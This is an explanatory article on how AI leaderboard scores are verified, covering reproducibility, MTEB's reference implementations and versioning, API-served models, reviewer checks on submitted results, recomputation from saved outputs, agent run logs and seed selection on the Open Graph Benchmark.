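# Verifying Leaderboard Submissions: Reference Implementations, Review of Results, and Models Served Through APIs

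## What does a leaderboard score claim, and what does it mean to check it?

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or software bugs to repair, together with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Engineers use leaderboards to choose models, developers cite them in announcements, and researchers use them to track progress. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, counted 1,045 leaderboards for large models alone. In many cases the organisers did not run the model themselves but received the score from someone else, often the company or research group that built it.

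A row in a leaderboard gives a model's name, a benchmark's name and a percentage. It is shorthand for a longer claim, roughly that this version of the model, given this version of the tasks with these instructions and settings, produced answers that this scoring software marked correct that percentage of the time. The table omits most of these details, so checking a score means recovering them and then seeing whether the claim holds.

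### From a task to a published row

GPQA Diamond is a simple example, with 198 difficult science questions that each have four possible answers. The evaluation code (the software that sends tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them) places each question inside a prompt template, a block of text with instructions for how to respond. It sends this prompt to the model with some sampling settings, chiefly the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A text-matching rule then extracts the model's chosen letter from the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the share of answers that match, usually averaged over several runs of the whole set. Someone enters the score in a record with the model's name and whatever other details they think to include, and the leaderboard software turns the record into a row.

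The research group Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and found that no two used quite the same prompt template. The four had three different default temperatures. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for one model, gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about twelve questions. Scores from repeated runs of a single implementation varied just as widely, so Epoch could not attribute the gap to the settings.

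Scores on tests of agents (models that act over many steps) also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Epoch reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's result by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Evaluation code can matter as much on multiple-choice questions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA 65B, an older model for which different evaluation code produced published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the exam benchmark MMLU.

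To reproduce a score, someone therefore needs to know at least five things. The first four follow the versioning scheme that *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes for the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). MTEB tests models that turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare passages by meaning.

- The dataset version: the exact revision of the questions and answers, which changes whenever someone removes duplicates or corrects labels.
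- The task version: the procedure that makes a test out of those data, such as how the code draws its samples.
- The code version: the release of the evaluation package.
- The model version: a particular set of trained parameters, or a particular version that a provider offers under a name.
- The prompts and settings, including the scaffold if the model acts as an agent.

The task version is the easiest of these to overlook. A new version of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, came out in March 2026. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), it added a language model to judge part of the outcome on 40 retail tasks and edited some retail and airline tasks without changing their identifiers. Two results with the same task identifier may therefore come from different tasks.

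Prompts can differ between models on a leaderboard for good reason. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that evaluators always score outputs in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompt to each model when they want to see the best it can do. A reader who knows only that two models were tested on the same benchmark cannot tell whether the evaluators adapted the prompts.

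Published records seldom hold all five items. Batzner and colleagues gathered results in 31 reporting formats into one repository. Averaged over the formats, 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the platform that ran the model. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) drew its run data from the same repository and checked for only the most basic fields, which were the temperature and the limit on answer length, plus three more for agents. At least one was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where both a developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers none. Contributors may have left out some details when copying results from papers and web pages, but anyone who starts from the public record still lacks them.

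SWE-bench does better than most leaderboards because its maintainers publish a result on each task for nearly every submission. But the submissions' metadata do not identify models and scaffolds in machine-readable form, so *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) matches model names by hand and infers scaffolds from submission titles. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

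### Recomputing, rerunning and validity

Checking a leaderboard score can mean checking whether the number follows from the answers the model gave, whether a new run would give the same number, or whether the number measures what people take it to measure.

A reviewer can recompute a score without running the model by applying the benchmark's scoring rule to the saved outputs and comparing the total with the reported one. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two agent leaderboards this way from their published files and found grading errors large enough to change rankings. Recomputation takes little compute, but it works only if someone kept the outputs and released them. It also can't detect answers that came from a different model or from a person.

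Rerunning means giving the tasks to the model again. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) call work reproducible when a repeat uses the same data and the same analytical tools, and robust when the result survives a different analysis of the same data, such as a rewrite of the code. Most leaderboard checks aim for reproducibility in this sense. But Pineau and colleagues note that the code behind a result may contain mistakes, which anyone who runs it again will repeat.

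A rerun does not always settle whether a score is correct. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, and compared the official and new scores question by question. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed, a rate consistent with randomness in sampling. On a synthetic reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and all scored zero, while the local run produced text and scored slightly above zero. The scores on a third benchmark could not be compared because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows, so the same recipe picked out different examples. None of these mismatches involved a dishonest submitter, and an overall percentage would have hidden the cause of each.

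Independent figures for the same model and benchmark are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported the same metric, 51.9% contained scores that differed by more than a 5% threshold. The threshold makes no allowance for chance, and the organisations often used different setups, so this does not mean that half of all scores are wrong. Epoch AI found that developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond matched independent runs.

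*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability of interest. Its example is GSM8K, which tests multi-step mathematical reasoning (the phenomenon) through school word problems (the task) and counts exact matches with the right answer (the metric). A GSM8K score could be the same on every run and still be poor evidence of reasoning, for instance if the model had seen the problems in training. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity. The subject here is recomputing and rerunning scores, and inspecting a submission cannot settle whether a benchmark is valid because validity concerns the benchmark's design.

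### Where leaderboards get their scores

How far anyone can recompute or rerun a score depends on how the leaderboard obtained it. Leaderboards commonly obtain scores in one of four ways, and Zhao and colleagues found that about one leaderboard in seven combined more than one way of working.

In the simplest case, scores are self-reported. Whoever ran the model publishes a figure, and the leaderboard collects it. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system of this kind, launched in February 2026 by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, an entry needs only a dataset, a task and a value. The dataset revision, a link to logs and notes on the setup are optional. Anyone can propose a score for anyone else's model, and the site labels it "community" while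 the proposal is open. A "verified" badge appears only if a cryptographic token shows that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own job service. In the survey by Zhao and colleagues, 644 leaderboards accepted records from outside, and 564 of those belonged to one site, Papers With Code, where registered users could freely add, change or delete results.

With a hidden test set, the organisers publish the questions, keep the answers private and score the predictions people submit. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) describes one such test, MERA Multi, a Russian-language benchmark for models that handle images, audio and video. Participants run the supplied code on their own machines and upload the resulting files to a platform that scores them automatically. If they want the score on the public leaderboard, experts first examine the log files. Private answers make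 it much harder to tune a model to the test, but the organisers do not see the model run. Zhao and colleagues warn that contributors can doctor outputs before sending them, and suggest that organisers rerun a sample.

On other leaderboards, such as MTEB, submitters hand over code and result files for people to review. An MTEB submitter opens a pull request, a proposed change to a public repository that others can comment on before a maintainer accepts it. MTEB also requires published code that runs the model. The leaderboard used to collect self-reported figures from model pages, but its maintainers had trouble reproducing them, often because a model needed a particular prefix or prompt that the evaluation code did not supply. Review takes volunteers' time, and *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, limits it by having submitters state whether they want the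 maintainers to verify their results. If they don't, the maintainers accept the files without recomputing anything, and the results go on a separate leaderboard.

Finally, the organisers can run the tests themselves. *La Leaderboard* (2025), which covers Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America, lets anyone add a model to a queue. The system stores the identifier of the model's latest revision and evaluates the model with a standard package, and the organisers publish the command they used. Outside Papers With Code, roughly nine in ten of the leaderboards that Zhao and colleagues surveyed did at least some of their testing centrally. Organisers who run the tests know exactly which code and settings they used, but they have to pay for the computing, which can be too expensive for a small group. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other results from official leaderboards,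 where it acknowledges that it relies on the benchmark's creators to verify submissions.

### Open weights, APIs and the trust assumption

A rerun requires access to the model, and there are two main kinds of access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, and run the model on their own hardware. The open-weight models that NIST assessed in 2026 include DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. An API-served model stays on its provider's machines. Outsiders send requests to an endpoint, meaning an address and a model name, and receive answers without getting the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest public models this way.

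MTEB accepts both kinds. For a proprietary model, the published code may simply call the provider's API. In June 2025, Chung and colleagues wrote that this introduces "a trust assumption that the API consistently serves the same model version". If that assumption fails, nothing else in the submission can make up for it. The dataset, task and code can all carry exact version numbers while the model behind the endpoint changes, for example through a routine update.

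Suppose a reviewer repeats an API submission six months later and the score is four points lower. The submitter may have overstated the result, the drop may be due to chance, or the provider may have put a different model behind the same name. The reviewer cannot tell which explanation is right from the two scores alone. A matching score would show only that the endpoint now does about as well on those tasks as the submitter reported. Organisers who run their own tests also depend on the provider, because they send their requests to the same endpoint.

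Open weights remove the difficulty only for people who run the model themselves. Many evaluators instead rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, every model's score varied with the host, and Epoch judged that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in evaluation results.

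## What does a reference implementation fix?

A reference implementation is published code that loads or calls a model exactly as the submitter ran it to get the score. MTEB now requires one, but for years the leaderboard copied its scores from model cards, the pages on Hugging Face where developers describe their models.

The card for embed-english-v3.0, an embedding model that Cohere offers through an API, is typical. For a classification test built from Amazon reviews, its Hugging Face metadata gave the dataset's name, language, split and exact revision, and an accuracy of 81.30, which the page labelled "self-reported". The entry did not specify the prompts, the settings or the version of the evaluation code. Cohere's uploaded files included a 47-byte configuration file and a tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces), but no weights, so a visitor could not have run the model from these files.

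Scores on a model's card could also change while the model stayed the same. In *Fix SummEval scores*, Muennighoff raised one of a model's results on SummEval from 25.66 to 31.02. SummEval measures how well a model's similarity scores track people's ratings of machine-written summaries. The edit changed only the card and cited a pull request in MTEB's code. A reader could not have told from the earlier score alone which version of the code had produced it.

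The leaderboard's program relied on handwritten lists for some outside models. When the user zyznull proposed an edit to them in *update metadata for gte v1.5 series models*, the lists contained little more than a link to the provider's documentation and a vector length for the API model voyage-lite-02-instruct.

MTEB has since stopped accepting results through model metadata. A submitter first adds the model to the mteb software package, then runs the benchmark with that package and submits the result files to a central repository, where people review them. The leaderboard uses only results from that repository. Each result file therefore has a matching piece of code and records the versions of the package, dataset and model that produced it.

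### What an embedding model does with a prefix

The list of numbers that an embedding model makes from a text is called a vector. Training arranges these vectors so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0. In a retrieval task, the evaluation code computes a vector for every passage in a collection and another for the query, then sorts the passages by their similarity to the query. The model scores well if the relevant passages come near the top.

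Some models need a label in front of each text. For the E5 models, this is "query: " before a search query and "passage: " before a document. The model processes the label as ordinary text and computes each word's representation from the words around it, so adding or removing the label changes the whole vector. During training with these labels, E5 learned to put a question close to passages that answer it. Without them, it may instead put the question close to texts with similar wording.

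Suppose someone searches for "how long is a passport valid". Passage A, "Adult passports expire after ten years", answers the query. Passage B, "How long is the wait for a passport?", shares more words with the query but does not answer it. The vectors below are invented and have two numbers each, while real ones have hundreds or thousands. Each vector has length one, so the dot product of two vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them.

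| | Query | Passage A | Passage B | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With prefixes | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.60) | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Without prefixes | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.54 | 0.94 |

With the prefixes, A's similarity is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.96, and A ranks first. Removing them moves B to first and A drops to second. nDCG, a common retrieval measure, gives a single relevant passage at rank r a value of 1/log₂(r + 1), so the score for this query falls from 1 to 0.63. The program still finishes without an error and writes a normal-looking result file.

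### Six causes of failed reproduction

Missing prefixes were the first of six problems that Chung and colleagues encountered when they tried to reproduce the scores on model cards. The BGE models, which also use prefixes, had done much worse in MTEB's runs than their developers reported because MTEB's code ran them without prefixes. Once the maintainers added support for prefixes, they could reproduce the reported performance.

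The second problem was that some models, such as the Nomic models, use different prompts for different types of task. One model's instruction is "Identify the topic/theme/category of the text" for clustering and "Retrieve semantically similar text" for similarity tasks, according to a metadata file on Hugging Face for MTEB Arena, a separate site for comparing embedding models. Evaluation code that stores only one prompt per model can't run such a model properly.

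Third, models differ in where the prompt goes. Chung and colleagues report that in retrieval, E5-mistral takes prompts on both queries and passages, while NV-Embed takes them on queries only. They cite pull request 1436 in MTEB's repository as an example of this problem. The Hugging Face card for a later version of NV-Embed, *NV-Embed-v2*, asks for an instruction with each query that describes the task, such as "Given a question, retrieve passages that answer the question".

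The fourth cause is normalisation, which means scaling every vector to length one. Some models, including Nomic's ModernBERT, leave this step to the user. If the evaluation code then ranks by plain dot product, long vectors get an advantage unrelated to meaning. In the example above, suppose passage B's vector with prefixes were (3.00, 0.00) instead of (1.00, 0.00). Its direction would be the same, so its cosine with the query would still be 0.60, but its dot product would be 1.80, ahead of A's 0.96.

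Fifth, some models take extra arguments when they encode text. For example, jina-v3 has a task_type argument, which loads a small set of additional weights (a LoRA) suited to the kind of task. Two people can download the same files and still run different weights if one of them leaves the argument out.

Finally, a model may need more than one stage. CDE (contextual document embeddings) first processes documents from the collection and stores the results, then uses them when it encodes each text. Code that skips the first stage and just passes texts to the model in batches does not run the method that CDE's developers tested.

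DeepInfra's *Nemotron 3 Embed 8B*, a hosting company's page for a 2026 model, still tells users to add "query:" and "passage:". For the smaller model in that family, NVIDIA saves the prompts and normalisation settings with the weights, and Sentence Transformers, a standard library, reads them automatically, so people who run the model locally are less likely to leave out the prompts. But NVIDIA's configuration for running MTEB against an endpoint leaves the query and document templates empty by default, so whoever runs the test has to know whether the model needs them.

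### The ModelMeta record

MTEB keeps this knowledge in a record called ModelMeta, one for each model. MTEB's *Models*, a page of its documentation, distinguishes a model's metadata, such as its licence and maximum input length, from its implementation, the workflow that lets others run it again with the same prompts and settings. ModelMeta holds the first and points to the second. These fields matter most for checking a score:

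- **loader**: the function that loads the model or connects to it. If the field is empty, MTEB treats the model as not implemented and refuses to load it, so a model can have an entry without any code that runs it.
- **revision**: the version of the model. For open weights on Hugging Face this is normally a commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies one exact state of the files. If someone requests a revision other than the recorded one, the package stops with an error.
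- **prompts**: these sit among the settings that the package passes to the loader. For an E5-style model, the entry pairs "query" with the text "query: " and "passage" with "passage: ". Prompts can also come from a configuration file stored with the weights.
- **open_weights**: true if outsiders can download the parameters.
- **license**: the terms of release, which the documentation requires whenever open_weights is true.
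- **training_datasets**: the benchmark datasets that the developer used in training. MTEB computes a "zero-shot" score from this list, which depends on the developer's honesty.

Automated checks catch some mistakes before a person looks at the record. They test whether the metadata is complete and whether the model loads. Other tests confirm that the evaluation code passes prompts to the model as intended. For speed, many tests use tasks with two or three examples and fake models that return random vectors. These tests can detect that a prompt never reached the model, but not that its wording was wrong.

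A run can also finish without a reference implementation. If MTEB has no entry for a model, the package tries to build one from the model's Hugging Face page and usually loads the model through Sentence Transformers. This works for many models, but a model that needs custom steps could run without them. Users can also override the recorded settings. The package then stores the changes and adds them to the experiment's name, so the result is not mistaken for a run with the original settings.

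Fixing the prompts makes a score repeatable, but someone still has to choose them. MTEB gives the model's code a description of the task, including its type and which part of the dataset it comes from. Chung and colleagues defend this as realistic, because users usually know what they are using a model for. It also lets a submitter write a separate prompt for every task in the benchmark. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) found that favourable prompts could put any of the models they studied in first place. They recommend that benchmarks test several prompts or report how much the score depends on them. Enevoldsen is also one of MTEB's maintainers. A reference implementation at least makes the chosen prompt public, so that others can try different ones.

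### What the record holds for an API model

The loader for an open-weights model fetches a particular set of files, while the loader for an API-served model can only send requests. MTEB's guide for contributors, *Adding a Model*, uses the embedding company Voyage as its example. The loader is short. It imports Voyage's client library and receives a model name and a revision. The guide requires a library version of at least 1.0.0 and below 2.0.0, so that an update does not break the code. This restriction applies to software on the user's machine and does not affect which model Voyage runs on its servers.

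In a tutorial by the database company Pinecone, a call to OpenAI contains only the texts and the model name, "text-embedding-ada-002". A call to Cohere also includes the label "search_document", which marks the texts as documents. The label serves the same purpose as a prefix, but Cohere's servers apply it. A reference implementation can record that the submitter sent the label, but not what the servers did with it.

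Neither call has a place for a revision. The submitter chooses the revision string in the record, and these requests don't send it to the provider. Hugging Face's *model meta*, a copy of the MTEB Arena metadata, lists the revision as "1" for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 and a Google model. In the Arena's own file, the open-weight model jina-embeddings-v2-base-en has a full commit hash. For both kinds of model, MTEB checks the revision by comparing the requested string with the recorded one. For an API model, the check would still accept "1" even if the provider had changed the model.

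Other fields are often blank. In MTEB's *Text Model*, a list of supported models, the entry for the open-weight gte-Qwen1.5-7B-instruct gives an Apache 2.0 licence, 7.7 billion parameters and 28.8 GB of memory. For Cohere's four version 3 models, all three fields are marked "not specified". The entry for Cohere's multilingual model also gives a vector length of 512 and no input limit, whereas the English one gives a vector length of 1,024 and an input limit of 512 tokens. Someone seems to have typed the multilingual model's input limit into the vector length field. An automated check for a whole number would accept either length, but anyone with an account could find the right one by counting the numbers in a returned vector.

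A reference implementation for an API model is still better than a score from the provider alone. OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, reports an MTEB score of 64.6% for text-embedding-3-large. With the code in the package, an outsider can send the model the same texts in the same form and score the results. At the guide's prices, a million pages of about 800 tokens each would cost roughly $104 to embed. Because the client code and prompts are fixed, the submitter's undocumented settings are unlikely to explain any difference in the new score.

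### Versions and breaking changes

MTEB versions its datasets, tasks, models and code separately so that a change to one does not quietly alter results that depend on the others. Each task refers to a specific revision of its dataset. When the maintainers change a task's procedure, they publish a new version of the task, and its name may include the version number, as in Banking77Classification.v2. Results from the old version keep the old name.

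The code has a three-part version number. Under the maintainers' rules, a major release (a change in the first part) can break users' programs, a minor release (the second) adds tasks or datasets without affecting existing results, and a patch (the third) fixes bugs or documentation. These rules concern compatibility, and even a patch can change scores if it fixes a bug in a scoring function.

The maintainers did not always follow these rules. Model developers complained that minor and patch releases sometimes broke their programs, and Chung and colleagues acknowledge that frequent users found this confusing and frustrating. They attribute most of the trouble to a large rewrite that MTEB needed when it expanded to many languages, and say they have since put more emphasis on compatibility with older versions. If a submitter's model code stops working after a small update, a reviewer checking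 the score has to either reconstruct the old setup or repair the code, and a repair may change how the model runs.

Version 2 of the MTEB package came out in October 2025. In the announcement (MTEB, 2025), the maintainers explained that years of contributions had left the package bloated and hard to maintain, and that they wanted a structure they could extend without further breaks. The release changed how people start an evaluation and how a model receives its input. Custom models used to get a plain list of sentences, but now get batches that can also contain images. The maintainers had already converted the models in the package, but developers had to adapt any private code. The new major version number indicated that users' programs might stop working.

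Later code partly bears out the promise. The package still accepts a field that an older ModelMeta used for one class of models, and converts it to the new format with a warning. It handles renamed models in a similar way. But the code changes very often. *mteb 2.27.22* (Enevoldsen, Tazi and Reimers, 2026) lists 26 releases in the first 23 days of November 2026, six of them on one day. Two submissions from the same month can easily come from different releases, so a result file has to record the exact release.

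Even the exact release does not determine all the software. Chung and colleagues aim for "identical results across different machines and environments", and fix the random seeds of some tasks to that end. But mteb 2.27.22 works with any version of the Transformers library from 4.40 up to but not including 6.0, and any version of PyTorch from 2.0, so two people with the same release may run a model on quite different versions of both libraries. Repeating an early result exactly may also require an old version of Python, because the maintainers tested the package on Python 3.9 to 3.12 in 2025, while the current release needs at least 3.11.

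Two features of version 2 affect reruns. The package can download all public results and skip any evaluation that already has one. This saves computing time, but a reviewer who leaves the feature on may get the published score back without running the model. The package can also save a model's predictions, though this is optional. For a retrieval task, the saved file lists the similarity between each query and the documents it was matched with, so anyone with the file can rebuild the rankings and recompute the score without access to the model.

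## What do reviewers of a submitted result check?

An MTEB submitter opens one pull request for the model's code and another for its results, and each has a checklist to fill in.

For the code, MTEB has submitters confirm that the package can load the model, that they have tried it on a representative set of tasks, and that the public can download the model or reach it through an API. If a paper has already reported scores for the model, submitters should also reproduce its results on at least one benchmark and include them in the request. A missing prefix would probably show up as a gap between the reported and reproduced scores, but a model without a paper has no reported scores to compare.

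The checklist for results is separate. BaoLocPham (2026), in *Add results for VN-MTEB*, submitted scores for a Vietnamese version of the benchmark under a list of five statements:

- The model has a report or a similar description.
- It has a reference implementation in the package, which may call an API.
- The results come from that implementation.
- The model is publicly available.
- The submitter has not trained on the evaluation datasets, including their training portions, or has said so clearly.

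A reviewer can look up the report, the code and the model in a few minutes. The other two statements are harder to check. A result file doesn't prove that the reference implementation produced it, because a submitter could have run altered code or typed in the numbers. The statement about training data begins "I solemnly swear", but the submitter may have had no part in building the model. BaoLocPham, for example, submitted results for models from several other groups. Such a submitter can truthfully say "I have not trained on" the test data even if the developer did.

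### The automatic comparison

On the results repository, a program posts a comparison under the pull request. For each task it gives the new score, the best score on record, the model that holds the record, and whether the new model's declared training data include the task. Below the table it lists the tasks on which the model has "high performance". In this pull request, those were the tasks where the new score beat the record. Three rows for one model, AITeamVN's Vietnamese_Embedding, show how this works:

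| Task | New score | Best score on record | Listed as high performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora-VN | 0.6100 | 0.5668 | Yes |
| GreenNodeTableMarkdownRetrieval | 0.3972 | 0.3502 | Yes |
| TRECCOVID-VN | 0.2732 | 0.7742 | No |

Cheating and training on the test both tend to raise scores, so it makes sense to list the high ones. But setup errors, such as missing prefixes, usually lower scores. The program does not list the third row, where the score is about a third of the record, so a person has to notice it and ask whether the model is bad at that task or something went wrong in the run.

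The training-data column helps explain some of the high scores. Another model in the same pull request, from the company GreenNode, also beat the record on GreenNode's own table-search task, scoring 0.3567. The program marks that task as part of the model's declared training data, which probably explains the score. AITeamVN's model scored even higher, but its declared training data doesn't include the task. It may be the better model, or the declaration may be incomplete.

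Some of the alarms are false. On a Spanish retrieval task, the program gave the best score on record as 0.0144 and listed the model bge-m3, which scored 0.4402, as a high performer. But a reference model in the same row scored 0.4196, so bge-m3's result was ordinary. The reference model's score may also have been new in this pull request, and so not yet on record.

### A challenged score

According to MTEB's *Submit Results*, the maintainers aim to finish a review in under a week and may ask about suspicious results or possible data leakage. The discussion is public, and Chung and colleagues invite community members as well as maintainers to question unusual patterns. Only the maintainers can merge the pull request, and the scores appear on the leaderboard about a day after the merge.

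The Vietnamese pull request took much longer. On 5 March 2026 Roman Solomatin (Samoed), an MTEB maintainer, commented on a file with a main score of 0.412371, pointing out the "very big gap between v1 and v2", 0.79 against 0.41. BaoLocPham did not know whether the model's developers had changed its weights between the two versions. Solomatin suspected a known issue in MTEB's own code and suggested rerunning the task with a release older than 2.9.0.

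If the older release had brought the score back from 0.41 to 0.79, the software would have been the likely cause. If not, Solomatin could have turned to the weights or the settings. But the contributor no longer had the computing resources to run the test. Solomatin also questioned a second file, with a score of 0.079, and could not see how anyone had got the earlier result.

Kenneth Enevoldsen, another maintainer, later offered to help with the reruns. BaoLocPham replied that eight Vietnamese models showed no large gaps between versions and asked for help with the others. Enevoldsen was willing, but suggested opening a separate issue for those models and removing the invalid results so that the maintainers could merge the valid ones. The contributor agreed, but on 16 April a program marked the request as stale. The contributor said they were still working on it, and the request was still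 open the next day, six weeks after the first challenge.

Nobody in this exchange suspected cheating. Solomatin caught the problem because there was an earlier result to compare with. A first result of 0.41 on a new task might have passed without comment. The contributor could not rerun the task and the reviewers could not find the cause from the files, so the practical choice was to leave out the doubtful scores.

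The amount of material also makes review hard. The program's report on this pull request covered more than fifty models, apparently because the branch included other people's commits, and GitHub's size limit cut the report off partway through. One of those commits, which added results for Thai, listed the graphics card and the versions of two software packages. The results checklist requires neither, though both would help explain a gap like the one Solomatin found.

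### Checking a score from saved outputs

MTEB's reviewers usually see scores without the predictions behind them, since saving predictions is optional. Other leaderboards require the outputs, so their reviewers can check results much more quickly.

QueryGym is a toolkit for experiments in which a language model rewrites a search query before a search engine runs it. According to QueryGym's *Reproducibility & Leaderboard Submissions*, each entry needs three files: a record of the score and settings, the rewritten queries, and a "run file" with the documents that the search engine returned. Software checks the record without needing access to a language model. It validates the record when the toolkit writes it, when the contributor submits it, and when the leaderboard combines all the entries. It also compares the settings with a hash, a short code computed from them, to detect edits made by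 hand.

If the contributor is an outsider, a maintainer then scores the run file with a standard program and compares the result with the reported figure. This takes about 30 seconds. The maintainer runs the whole pipeline only if something looks suspicious, using the submitter's settings and comparing the new queries and run file with the old ones. For contributors with commit access (permission to change the repository), the documented procedure includes only the automatic checks.

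The quick check uses a published list of which documents are relevant to each query. Suppose a query has two relevant documents and the run file ranks them first and fourth. nDCG gives less credit to relevant documents lower in the ranking, so these two score 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect ranking would put them first and second and score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. The nDCG for the query is 1.43/1.63, or about 0.88. If the submitter had reported 0.95, the maintainer would see the error immediately.

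But someone who moved the second document from fourth place to second in the run file, and then computed the score from the edited file, would get a perfect 1, and so would the maintainer's program. Because the list of relevant documents is public, a dishonest submitter could write a perfect run file without running any search. Similarly, the record could name gpt-4.1-mini when the rewritten queries came from a stronger model or a person, and the recomputed score would still match.

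A full rerun would expose a run file that no search engine had produced. It is weaker evidence of which model was used, because gpt-4.1-mini runs behind an API and may rewrite the same query differently each time. Even a model on the tester's own machine can give varying output. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent one such model the same request three times at temperature zero and got two different decisions. So if a rerun produces slightly different queries, the maintainer has to judge how much difference is normal.

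Reruns can also miss mistakes that a fresh calculation would catch. AgentFairBench tests whether AI agents treat people differently when only the name on an application changes. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues tested whether agents asked for more information about some groups more often than others. They reported a p-value of 0.063, close to the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But their code had kept only the last of several repeated calls, which discarded two thirds of the main model's data. With all the data, the test showed no sign of a difference. A reviewer who recalculated the result from the raw records would probably have found the error.

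### When the output is an agent's work

Reviewers of agent submissions may want to see more than the final answer, so SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, collect logs of the runs as well as scores. A trajectory (the recorded sequence of an agent's messages and actions on one task) can show that the agent looked up the answer, or that the scoring program gave credit for work the agent never finished.

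Logs do not always show whether a run succeeded. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* examines the files left by completed runs, labels each run according to whether the files support the benchmark's claim, contradict it or leave it undecided, and then calculates bounds for the score. Suppose a benchmark reports 60 successes in 100 runs, and the files support 45 of those successes, contradict 5 and leave 10 undecided. The agent then succeeded on between 45 and 55 of those 60 tasks. Recomputing the score from the passes the benchmark recorded would still give 60.

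Trajectories also leave out anything the submitter did not record. An agent might have tried each task many times, with another program choosing the best attempt. If the submitter uploads only the chosen attempts, they look like the record of a single run. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, point out that two methods can have the same accuracy while one uses a thousand times as much text. They therefore say that a paper should report token use, running time and price, among other things. None of the eight agent benchmark papers they examined reported any of these three.

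Their audit started with a question much like the one Solomatin faced. Two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for what was nominally the same model from the same provider. After an afternoon with the reports and the benchmark's repository, the two auditors still could not decide which to cite. One score came from the official agent loop and the other from a custom one. The maintainers had since moved the official loop's version label, so even its exact version was hard to recover.

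Labels that can be reassigned are a problem for anyone who wants to rerun an agent benchmark. The tasks usually run inside a container, a packaged copy of an operating system with the necessary software. A paper can identify the container by a tag, such as "latest", which someone can later move to a different container, or by a digest, which is computed from the contents and changes whenever they do. Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored eight agent papers for disclosure, and none gave a digest. The eight averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older, non-agent benchmarks. One person did the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages deserve some caution, but it is easy to confirm whether a paper gives a digest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that they scored disclosure and not correctness, so a paper with a high score could still report a wrong result.

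### Relying on the submitter's word

The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) tests models that learn from networks, such as molecules or links between papers. Under the rules in OGB's *Leaderboards*, submitters run their own tests and enter the scores in a web form. The form also requires the benchmark version, the model's size, the hardware, any outside data, a paper or technical report, a contact person and a link to all the code. The code repository cannot be an empty placeholder. Submitters must also list the settings they tuned and the values they tried. The organisers keep this list but do not currently show it on the leaderboard.

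The organisers post the result after checking "the model validity", which takes about a week. Their rules do not commit them to a rerun. They ask submitters to make sure their results are correct and reproducible, and say they will remove invalid entries. This leaves most of the checking to readers, who can download the code and complain if it does not work.

For most datasets, OGB requires the average score over ten random seeds, with the standard deviation. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and some seeds give better models than others. OGB accepts either the seeds 0 to 9 or unfixed seeds, and strongly discourages choosing seeds that give good results.

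A rule against reporting only the best runs is nearly impossible to enforce when seeds aren't fixed. Suppose a model's accuracy varies across seeds in roughly a bell curve, with a standard deviation of half a point. A submitter who trained it 100 times and reported the ten best runs would raise the average by almost 0.9 points. The reported standard deviation would fall to about 0.2, so the inflated score would look more precise than an honest one. An organiser who looked at the form and the code would find nothing wrong. Training the model ten more times would reveal the difference, and fixing the seeds at 0 to 9 would make the comparison easier.

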